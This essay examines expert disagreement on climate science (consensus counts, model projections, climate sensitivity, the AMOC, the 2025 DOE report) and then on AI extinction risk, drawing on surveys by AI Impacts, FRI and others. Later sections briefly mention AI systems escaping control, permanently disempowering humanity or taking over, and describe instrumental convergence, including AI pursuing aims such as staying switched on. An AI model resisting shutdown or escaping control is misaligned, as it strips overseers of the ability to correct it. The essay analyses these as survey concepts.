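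The economist Richard Tol challenged the 2013 count on different grounds. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, Tol (2014) called the sample unrepresentative and the data poor, and estimated the consensus at 91%. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'*, traced this figure to Tol's assumption that when volunteers misrated a neutral abstract, the correct rating was about as likely to be a rejection as an endorsement. That assumption turned about 300 neutral abstracts into rejections, nearly quadrupling the number of rejections that the volunteers had recorded at any stage. In the actual data, only 1.8% of disputes over neutral abstracts ended in a rejection. Tol disputed the count but not the consensus, writing that the literature "overwhelmingly supports" human-caused warming.

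Legates, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'*, calculated a consensus of 0.3% from the same abstracts. They counted only abstracts that explicitly said people had caused most of the warming since 1950, so those that didn't give a share counted as not endorsing the consensus. Few abstracts give a share. In the 2013 count, 64 said that people were the main cause and 9 said that people caused less than half, which is 88% agreement among only 73 abstracts.

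Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) surveyed Earth scientists for *Consensus revisited*. Between 91% and 100% agreed that people were causing global warming, depending on the group's level of expertise. Of 153 confirmed climate experts, 98.7% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Agreement that rises with expertise is more informative than a high average, because we would expect it if the evidence persuades those who know it best. Doubters leaving the field could also produce this pattern, but that wouldn't change the physical evidence.

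None of these counts measured how dangerous scientists think the warming is. A politician who cites the 97% figure to support a prediction of catastrophe is treating agreement that the warming exists as evidence that it will be severe.

### Checking old projections

Climate scientists have been publishing projections of global temperature since 1970. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) examined 17 of them, from 1970 to the IPCC's 2001 report. They tested each projection out of sample, comparing it only with temperatures measured after its publication.

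A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. Some early modellers expected 450 ppm of CO2 by 2020, according to RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists. The actual level was about 414 ppm. Hausfather and colleagues therefore made two comparisons. The first was between projected and observed warming. For the second, they divided the warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. They then multiplied by 3.7, the approximate forcing from a doubling of CO2:

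warming per doubling of CO2 = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.5 watts per square metre, but the real forcing was 1.0 watt per square metre and the planet warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was 50% too high because the modeller overestimated how much people would emit. The modeller was still right about how the climate responds, since the projected and observed warming both work out to 2.2°C per doubling of CO2.

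| Projection | Warming | Warming per doubling of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell (1970) | Consistent | Too high |
| Rasool and Schneider (1971) | Too low | Too low |
| Nordhaus (1977) | Too high | Consistent |
| Schneider and Thompson (1981) | Too high | Consistent |
| Hansen and colleagues (1981), one scenario | Too low | Consistent |
| Hansen and colleagues (1988), two higher scenarios | Too high | Consistent |
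| Hansen and colleagues (1988), lowest scenario | Too low | Too high |
| Nine others | Consistent | Consistent |

Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming to within the 95% margin of error, and 14 did after the correction for forcing. A short or noisy comparison has a wider margin, which makes the test easier to pass. Hausfather and colleagues had only ten years of data to check the IPCC's 2007 projection against, so they left it out of their main analysis.

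Some of the successes were partly luck. Several modellers in the 1970s ignored the time the deep ocean takes to absorb heat, which made their models warm too fast. They also left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, which made the forcing too small. The two errors roughly cancelled, a possibility that Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz had warned about. Mitchell got the temperature right, but correcting for the forcing shows that the modelled response to CO2 was wrong.

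The results are still strong evidence, because the modellers made their projections before most of the warming occurred. But Hausfather and colleagues tested only projections of the Earth's average surface temperature, over a period in which it rose by about 1°C. The results provide much less support for projections of rainfall in one country or of the effects of 4°C of warming.

### Climate sensitivity

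Climate sensitivity, S, is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of CO2 in the air doubled and then stayed constant. Each doubling adds about the same forcing, so the eventual warming from a concentration of C ppm is approximately

warming = S × log₂(C / 280).

At 420 ppm, C / 280 is 1.5, and log₂ 1.5 is about 0.585.

| Sensitivity (S) | 420 ppm | 560 ppm | 840 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
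| 2°C | 1.2°C | 2.0°C | 3.2°C |
| 3°C | 1.8°C | 3.0°C | 4.8°C |
| 5°C | 2.9°C | 5.0°C | 7.9°C |

These figures are for CO2 alone. The temperature at any time also depends on other greenhouse gases, aerosols (tiny pollution particles that mostly cool the planet) and how much heat the oceans have yet to absorb.

Doubling the CO2 in the atmosphere would by itself cause only a little over 1°C of warming. The rest of the expected warming comes from feedbacks, in which warming causes changes that lead to more warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. Scientists understand these effects fairly well. They are less certain about clouds, which reflect sunlight but also trap heat, and form on scales too small for global models to represent directly.

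In 1979 a panel led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney put S between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and researchers barely narrowed that range over the next four decades. Then Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues (2020) combined three kinds of evidence: studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and temperatures in the distant past, including the last ice age. They found a 66% chance that S lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. Combining the evidence helped so much because each kind has different weaknesses. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, but it drew on this work, so its assessment adds little independent support.

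Some researchers dispute these figures. Nicholas Lewis (2022) reworked the calculation of Sherwood and colleagues with different statistical methods and some newer data, and got a central estimate of about 2.2°C. Vincent Cooper and colleagues (2024) re-examined the evidence from the last ice age and got 2.9°C, with less chance of very high values. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues (2025) found that models with a low sensitivity fail to reproduce the recent increase in how much heat the Earth retains, which counts against estimates like Lewis's.

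James Hansen, a former NASA scientist whose 1988 projections are in the table above, argues for a much higher value. In 2026 he and three colleagues claimed more than 99% certainty that S is between 4 and 5°C, according to Collapse2050's *Mainstream Climate Models Underestimate Imminent Warming*, a summary of their report. The IPCC considers values that high possible but gives them a fairly small chance, so Hansen differs from the IPCC mainly in how sure he is.

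All these researchers agree that S is well above zero, and nearly all their central estimates are between 2 and 5°C. They define S in much the same way but disagree about its value, and new measurements can favour one side or the other.

### The "hot model" problem

Dozens of research groups run climate models, and every few years they coordinate their simulations so that others can compare them. For the latest completed round, CMIP6, modellers added more detailed treatments of clouds, water and ice, and they expected the more realistic models to agree more closely. But *Climate simulations*, a NASA summary (Palm, 2022), explains that individual improvements can change how strongly a model responds to warming. Hausfather told Climate Foresight, in *The "hot model" problem*, that doubling CO2 leads to 5°C of warming or more in about 20% of the CMIP6 models.

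Many of these "hot" models also produced more warming over recent decades than thermometers had recorded. Earlier assessments had mostly averaged all the models equally. In 2021 the IPCC gave more weight to models that reproduced past warming well, and combined them with the separate evidence on sensitivity. According to the magazine Reason, this lowered projected warming by 0.2 to 0.7°C, depending on the emissions scenario.

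Other researchers kept using the plain average. Climate Foresight describes a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species from a simulated warming of 18°C by 2300. In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and four other climate scientists urged their colleagues to follow the IPCC. They suggested either studying the effects of a given amount of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when it occurs, or dropping models whose warming in response to gradually rising CO2 falls outside the IPCC's likely range. The second option would exclude about 40% of the models, according to *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022), which was presented at a workshop for researchers who study climate impacts.

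Metamodel's *How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts screening models against recent temperatures as a stopgap, but objects that it leaves open the main question of why models built on physics run too hot. Once assessors choose models because they match recent temperatures, that match also stops counting as independent evidence for those models. Hydrologists lose a test in the same way when they tune a groundwater model to the data they had set aside to check it.

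The assessors may also have removed the wrong models. Aris's *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (August 2026) reported on a study that graded the models in a new way and found that the hot ones were the accurate ones. By the study's estimate, existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C. One study with a new grading method is a weak reason to discard an assessment built on several kinds of evidence, but other researchers can apply the same grading to new data and, soon, to new models. Modellers began the next round, CMIP7, in spring 2026 and expected initial results by the end of the year, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026).

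The accuracy of the old projections therefore doesn't guarantee that a newer and more detailed model is right. Scientists need to test each generation of models separately, and they have had little time to test the most recent one.

### Recent acceleration

From 1970 to about 2010, the planet warmed by a little under 0.2°C per decade. The years 2023 and 2024 were then the hottest on record by a wide margin, and scientists began to argue about whether long-term warming had sped up.

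Temperature varies from year to year for natural reasons, mainly because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the record up to 2023 showed a change in the rate of warming that such variation couldn't explain. They found none since the 1970s. They calculated that their tests could detect only a rise of at least 55% in that rate, so they could have missed a smaller one.

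In a paper published in 2026, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf concluded that warming since 2015 had been faster than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945, at about 0.35°C per decade. They estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun had affected each year's temperature, then subtracted those effects so that a change would be easier to see. Their result depends on how accurately they removed the natural effects, and ten years is a short period from which to judge a trend.

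The two results are compatible, since the first team reported that they could not yet detect an acceleration, not that there was none. The cause is harder to establish. Hansen and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the acceleration to cleaner shipping fuel, which has put fewer cooling particles into the air since 2020. They infer that pollution had been hiding more warming than most scientists thought, and that sensitivity is therefore high. Bjørn Samset and colleagues (2025) instead emphasise the clean-up of air pollution in East Asia, especially China. A one-off effect of cleaner air would fade, while high sensitivity would mean more warming from all future emissions. Several more years of data should help separate these explanations.

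### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. It works because water in the far north becomes cold and salty enough to sink. Rain and melting ice make the water fresher and lighter, and warming makes it lighter still, so climate scientists expect the circulation to weaken. A weaker circulation would carry less salt north, which would weaken it further. Beyond some point, this feedback could shut the circulation down. Northern Europe would then become much colder and tropical rains would shift, seriously affecting farming.

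In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Two years later Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea temperatures since 1870 to estimate that a collapse would probably come between 2025 and 2095. When Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) varied the assumptions and datasets behind this method, the predicted date ranged from 2050 to 8065. A range that wide is almost useless to planners, and it shows that the earlier estimate depended heavily on choices other researchers could reasonably make differently.

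Later papers disagree about the past as well as the future. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they have to infer its earlier strength. Many had concluded from a patch of cool water south of Greenland that the circulation had weakened since the mid-twentieth century. Jens Terhaar and colleagues (2025) estimated its strength from the heat exchanged between the sea and the air, and found no decline since the 1960s.

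Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions, including a quadrupling of CO2. The circulation weakened in all of them but didn't stop, because winds over the Southern Ocean continued to draw deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) looked at the smaller number of simulations that continue beyond 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions, 37% of those with intermediate emissions and 25% of those with low emissions. The weakening that led to a shutdown often began decades before 2100.

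The two groups differ partly because they define a collapse differently and look at different periods. If the circulation lost most of its strength but still moved some water, only one of the definitions would count that as a collapse. Other disagreements are more direct. David Bonan and colleagues (2025) used observations to correct the models and expected the circulation to weaken by 18% to 43% by the end of the century. Valentin Portmann and colleagues (2026), also using observations, expected it to weaken by about half.

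Nobody has observed a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation with modern instruments, so models of one can't be validated directly. There is evidence of abrupt changes during the last ice age, but huge ice sheets made conditions very different then. The models also have structural uncertainty, because they may leave out something important, such as the right amount of meltwater from Greenland, and their agreement could reflect a shared fault. Experts broadly agree on the mechanism of a collapse but not on how close the threshold is.

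### Could climate change cause extinction?

Even a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would fall far short of killing everyone. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They called the subject "dangerously underexplored" and proposed a research programme on it, but gave no probability of extinction.

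They had four reasons for concern. Climate change has contributed to the fall of earlier societies and to each of the five mass extinctions in the fossil record. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could weaken many societies at once, so that a failure in one spreads to others. And it could leave survivors less able to recover from a later catastrophe. A passage reproduced in Rufus Pollock's *Climate Endgame* (2022) adds that by 2100 carbon release may pass thresholds that triggered earlier mass extinctions.

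The historical evidence is weaker than it may sound. The societies that collapsed were regional, and their people usually moved or changed how they lived rather than dying out. Most of the mass extinctions took place over many thousands of years, among species that couldn't grow food indoors or build cooling systems. The other three reasons describe plausible chains of events, but nobody has estimated the probability of each step from much evidence.

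Kemp and colleagues make a stronger argument about risk management. In *Climate change* (2022), the University of Cambridge's press release on the paper, Kemp says that the range of possible warming has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely but not negligible. In the table of sensitivities, for example, if CO2 reached 840 ppm, the eventual warming would be 4.8°C with a sensitivity of 3°C, but 7.9°C with a sensitivity of 5°C. Damage probably rises faster than temperature, so a small chance of extreme warming could account for a large part of the total risk, which researchers would miss if they studied only the most likely outcomes.

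Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal with *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They pointed out that researchers had already published thousands of papers based on very high emissions, which no longer looked plausible, and warned that exaggerating the danger also does harm. Kemp and colleagues answered that studying extreme temperatures is different from studying how societies would cope with them, and that even moderate emissions could cause extreme warming if the climate proved very sensitive.

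Recent developments support the critics' view of emissions. The highest scenario for the new round of models gives 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.9°C for the scenario behind many earlier worst-case studies, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026). Modellers use 2100 as a convenient cut-off, but warming continues after it, and the same article gives a one-in-four chance of reaching 4°C by 2150 if today's policies continue.

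The most extreme physical possibility is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans would boil away. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues (2013) concluded that human emissions are "probably insufficient" to cause one. Short of that, some regions would stay cool enough to live in even after very large warming. Ord, in *The Precipice*, therefore finds it hard to see how climate change could kill everyone directly. He still puts the chance that climate change leads to an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000, mostly to allow for what scientists may have missed. This estimate is his personal judgment, and his definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes that leave survivors.

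The IPCC has not estimated the chance of human extinction. It assesses published research, and there is very little on this subject, so the lack of an estimate doesn't mean the IPCC has found extinction to be impossible. It describes deaths from heat, failed harvests, disease, flooded coasts and the loss of species, and estimates that between 3.3 and 3.6 billion people live in places highly vulnerable to climate change. It also says it can't rule out some unlikely but very damaging events, such as the rapid loss of an ice sheet. When Jim Skea became the IPCC's chair in 2023, he told a German magazine that the world would not end if it warmed by more than 1.5°C, but that it would be more dangerous.

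### The 2025 Department of Energy report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five researchers who have long criticised mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen them. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars.

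The five authors accepted that CO2 warms the planet. They argued that this effect may be weaker than the IPCC estimates, that the damage is smaller than people commonly believe, and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. They mainly disputed how serious the problem is and what to do about it, while the consensus studies had measured agreement about its cause.

About a month later, more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages. They went through the report chapter by chapter and argued that it used evidence selectively and misrepresented the papers it cited. The numbers on each side mean little, because a minister picked the five who wrote the report and the critics volunteered. The individual claims are more informative, since outsiders can check many of them.

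| Claim in the report | What other scientists answer |
|---|---|
| Climate models produce too much warming | True of some models, but the IPCC already corrects for them |
| Sensitivity may be lower than the IPCC estimates | Possible, but the report favours low estimates and gives other evidence little weight |
| There is no long-term trend in hurricanes striking the United States | The number is too small to show a trend reliably; hurricanes now bring heavier rain |
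| US tide gauges show no clear acceleration in sea level | Satellites show that the global rate has more than doubled since 1993 |
| Extra CO2 helps plants grow | True, but heat and drought can cancel the benefit to crops |

The critics were partly right on several of these points. For example, the IPCC has low confidence in long-term trends in how often hurricanes occur. But a true statement about one type of event in one country doesn't support the general conclusion that warming does little harm. The claim about sea level also generalizes from local evidence, because gauges at single ports reflect sinking land and local currents as well as changes in the global ocean.

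The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published a separate assessment in September 2025. Its purpose was to review the evidence published since the EPA's 2009 finding, not to evaluate the Department's report. The committee concluded that the finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it was now stronger. It called the evidence of current and future harm to health and welfare "beyond scientific dispute". This is a claim about the severity of harm to Americans from heat, smoke, floods and disease, and it is far weaker than a claim that climate change threatens extinction.

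Two federal decisions in early 2026 settled no scientific question. In January a federal judge ruled that the Department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group of five. In February the EPA withdrew its finding, mainly on the legal ground that Congress had never given it the power to regulate these emissions.

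## How far apart are AI experts on the risk of extinction?

AI experts disagree much more about the chance that AI will destroy humanity than climate scientists do about climate sensitivity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Few researchers hold views that extreme, but when the research group AI Impacts surveyed the field in December 2024, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

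### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the fourth survey, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them.

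AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity, or disempower it about as severely and permanently. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, according to the commentator Richard Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* The mean is well above the median because some people gave very high figures, up to 100%. These estimates cover more than extinction, since a future in which AI systems permanently ruled over eight billion living people could count as disempowerment.

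In October 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the same question for the previous survey, which AI Impacts described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The median doubled in about a year, while the mean rose by about two percentage points. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their answers, and different people replied each time.

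Many researchers are both hopeful and worried. In a 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. According to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's peer-reviewed report on the survey, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. In 2024, 34% of researchers favoured a faster pace of development over the next five years, and 34% a slower one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety, so they agreed more about this than about how likely the harm is.

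### The people who didn't reply

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. In the combined results from three versions of the extinction question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about 2.5 percentage points, but it covers only the chance variation in random sampling, not any difference between the researchers who chose to reply and those who didn't.

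Suppose a share x of all the invited researchers would put the chance at 10% or more, and that they were k times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their share among the people who replied is then

kx / (kx + 1 − x).

If this equals 51%, the share among all the invited researchers depends on k as follows:

| How likely worried researchers were to reply, compared with others | Share of all invited researchers who put the chance at 10% or more |
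|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Five times as likely | 17% |

Self-selection could therefore change the result a great deal, but such views could be rare only if it were extreme. For the true share to be 5%, worried researchers would have to be about twenty times as likely to reply as the others.

Critics of the 2023 survey argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that its questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. They also objected to its links with effective altruism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate how worried the field is.

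Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She asks about extreme outcomes in four ways, so the findings don't depend on a single phrasing. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The invitations revealed little about the survey's content, and AI Impacts offered to pay respondents, which should have attracted some people with no special interest in the subject. AI Impacts also compared respondents with people who had not replied.

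This reply answers part of the criticism. The organisers' links to a movement that worries about AI give them a possible motive, but the critics would need to show that more neutral wording produces lower answers. But comparing two groups by their careers or publications can't show whether they hold the same views about extinction. A better check would be to pick a few hundred non-respondents at random, pay them enough that nearly all reply, and ask them only the main question.

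Self-selection may also skew surveys in other directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about how far AI can go. AI Impacts suspects that it reaches too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it collects addresses.

A self-selected group can have unusual views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a public event at Harvard University, who answered nearly the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. Even before the event began, the attendees' mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2%. Not all of the difference comes from self-selection, since the organisers changed the wording slightly and AI had advanced since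 2023.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly surveys the same panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy specialists. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of all people within five years. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these figures:

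| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each figure assumes that its scenario comes true. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at about 6%. Two people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the overall risk if they expect AI to develop at different speeds.

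A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, criticises how the institute describes its scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus don't expect a reliable household robot until about mid-2032, although the post acknowledges that their question has extra conditions. Panellists who expect less progress than in the slow scenario have no way to say how dangerous a world with so little progress would be.

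The forecasters' written reasons explain some of the disagreement. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. A person can doubt that AI will cause a global catastrophe and still expect it to cause a serious disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

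Experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in the panel's forecasts into disagreement between experts and the uncertainty each expert expressed. Across all the survey's questions, disagreement and uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation, and a median forecast shows neither.

### Wording effects

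Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of researchers to estimate the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group to estimate the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Most respondents answered only one version, so they did not contradict themselves. The second question probably made people picture a specific scenario, and people often judge a specific story to be more likely than a general category that includes it.

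A third version of the question covered the next 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% for the version with no time limit. Researchers may think most of the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

The same surveys show an even larger effect. In 2024, the median researcher expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. If a machine can do every task, it can do every job, so the dates should be close. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart.

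In an experiment that FRI published in 2023, members of the public who answered with a percentage gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5%. Others, who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in so many", gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Experts are more used to thinking about probabilities, so their answers may vary less, but the wide gap between their two dates suggests that the way a question is asked affects them too.

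Comparisons between answers to the same question are more reliable than the answers themselves. If respondents find it hard to turn a vague worry into a number, they probably had the same difficulty in both 2023 and 2024, so the rise in the mean may reflect a real, though small, change in opinion. Concluding that the chance of extinction is 10% because that was the median answer would be much riskier.

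### Why nobody can pool the figures

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%. These figures are much higher than those from AI Impacts and FRI, but the surveys also differ in ways other than who answered them.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median |
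|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 published AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Published AI researchers, about 10% of those invited | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |
| FRI, 2026 | A standing panel of experts | Death of more than 10% of people within five years, caused by AI | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

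The FRI and AI Impacts surveys asked about different outcomes, so an average of these medians would not be the probability of any particular outcome. If AI helped someone make a virus that killed a fifth of humanity, and the survivors rebuilt, that would count only in the FRI survey. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, that would count only in the AI Impacts survey. Because neither outcome includes the other, we can't say which survey should have produced the higher number.

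The figure reported as an expert's probability of "doom" can depend heavily on how doom is defined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 46% for Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. This was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%, and the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

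Some survey questions measure concern rather than probability. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered an open question. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is nearly certain. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

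Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found it very plausible, and 33% somewhat plausible. Respondents may have taken "major risk" to mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, and someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably call it plausible.

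### Who is an expert on AI risk?

The summit's attendees have probably spent more time on extinction risk than the typical author of a conference paper. If that makes them the real experts, their median of 25% deserves the most weight. But people seldom join the AI safety movement unless they already think the danger is serious, so their median would probably be high even if the danger were small.

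Researchers who build AI systems know what the systems can do, but not how governments would respond to an emergency or how a virus spreads. Superforecasters are practised at turning evidence into probabilities, and in a 2022 forecasting tournament they put the risk of extinction from AI much lower than specialists did. But their track records come from questions that resolve within months or a few years.

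Specialists in infectious disease, nuclear war and food supply know most about whether a particular attack could kill everyone, but they are largely missing from AI Impacts' surveys. Their absence could greatly affect the estimates. For example, an AI researcher might put the chance that people lose control of AI at 50%, and the chance that everyone then dies at 40%, for an overall risk of 20%. A specialist in epidemics might accept the first figure but think that even an engineered disease would almost always leave survivors. If the specialist put the second figure at 2%, the overall risk would be 1%.

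The AI researcher could reply that the specialist knows about diseases that nature or people have made, but a system cleverer than any virologist might find something worse or use several methods at once. The specialist could answer that intelligence doesn't remove every physical limit on how a disease spreads. Neither has the expertise to settle this alone, because the answer depends on both what such a system could do and how hard it is to kill every human.

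A median estimate also leaves out experts who think nobody knows enough to estimate the risk. In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers. Three professors of mathematics in Gothenburg put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others thought the chance was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little was known to make an estimate. In a survey that accepts only numbers, the third group would have to guess or skip the question.

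No group is expert on the whole question. It makes more sense to ask AI researchers what AI systems may soon be able to do, and biologists what a new disease could do, than to ask either group for one overall estimate of the risk. Someone would then have to combine the answers, which again raises the problem of whether the chain of premises has the right form.

### Familiarity and concern

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of AI safety and their reactions to its main arguments. He found two clusters of opinion, one that saw AI as a tool humans can control and another that saw it as an agent that might escape control. Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems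 with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with concepts like this.

Field suggests that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts better, which fits the view that people are unconcerned because they haven't encountered the arguments. But experts familiar with AI safety could be more worried than others even if learning the arguments changed nobody's mind. Suppose 30% of experts are worried to begin with, and 40% of the worried experts but only 10% of the others go on to study AI safety. Then 63% of the experts familiar with AI safety will be worried, compared with 22% of the rest.

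Knowing the vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of knowing the subject. People already worried about AI coined much of it, so an engineer might have thought carefully about whether a system would resist being switched off without ever hearing the term "instrumental convergence". If experts were tested on astrological terms, those who knew the most would probably also be the most likely to believe in astrology.

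Well-informed sceptics are easy to find, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of scepticism. LeCun has argued about the subject in public for years. Trötzmüller's sceptics all came from a movement in which the arguments are well known. In a later adversarial collaboration, sceptical forecasters spent weeks discussing the arguments with worried experts and hardly changed their estimates. Ignorance may still explain why some researchers who have never looked into the subject are unconcerned. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning AI researchers to read either the best arguments for concern or something unrelated, then questioning them again some months later. A second experiment should do the same with the best sceptical arguments, since worried people may not have come across those either.

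### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. The AI Impacts surveys can't confirm that his colleagues believe this, because the surveys probably reach too few employees of the leading companies.

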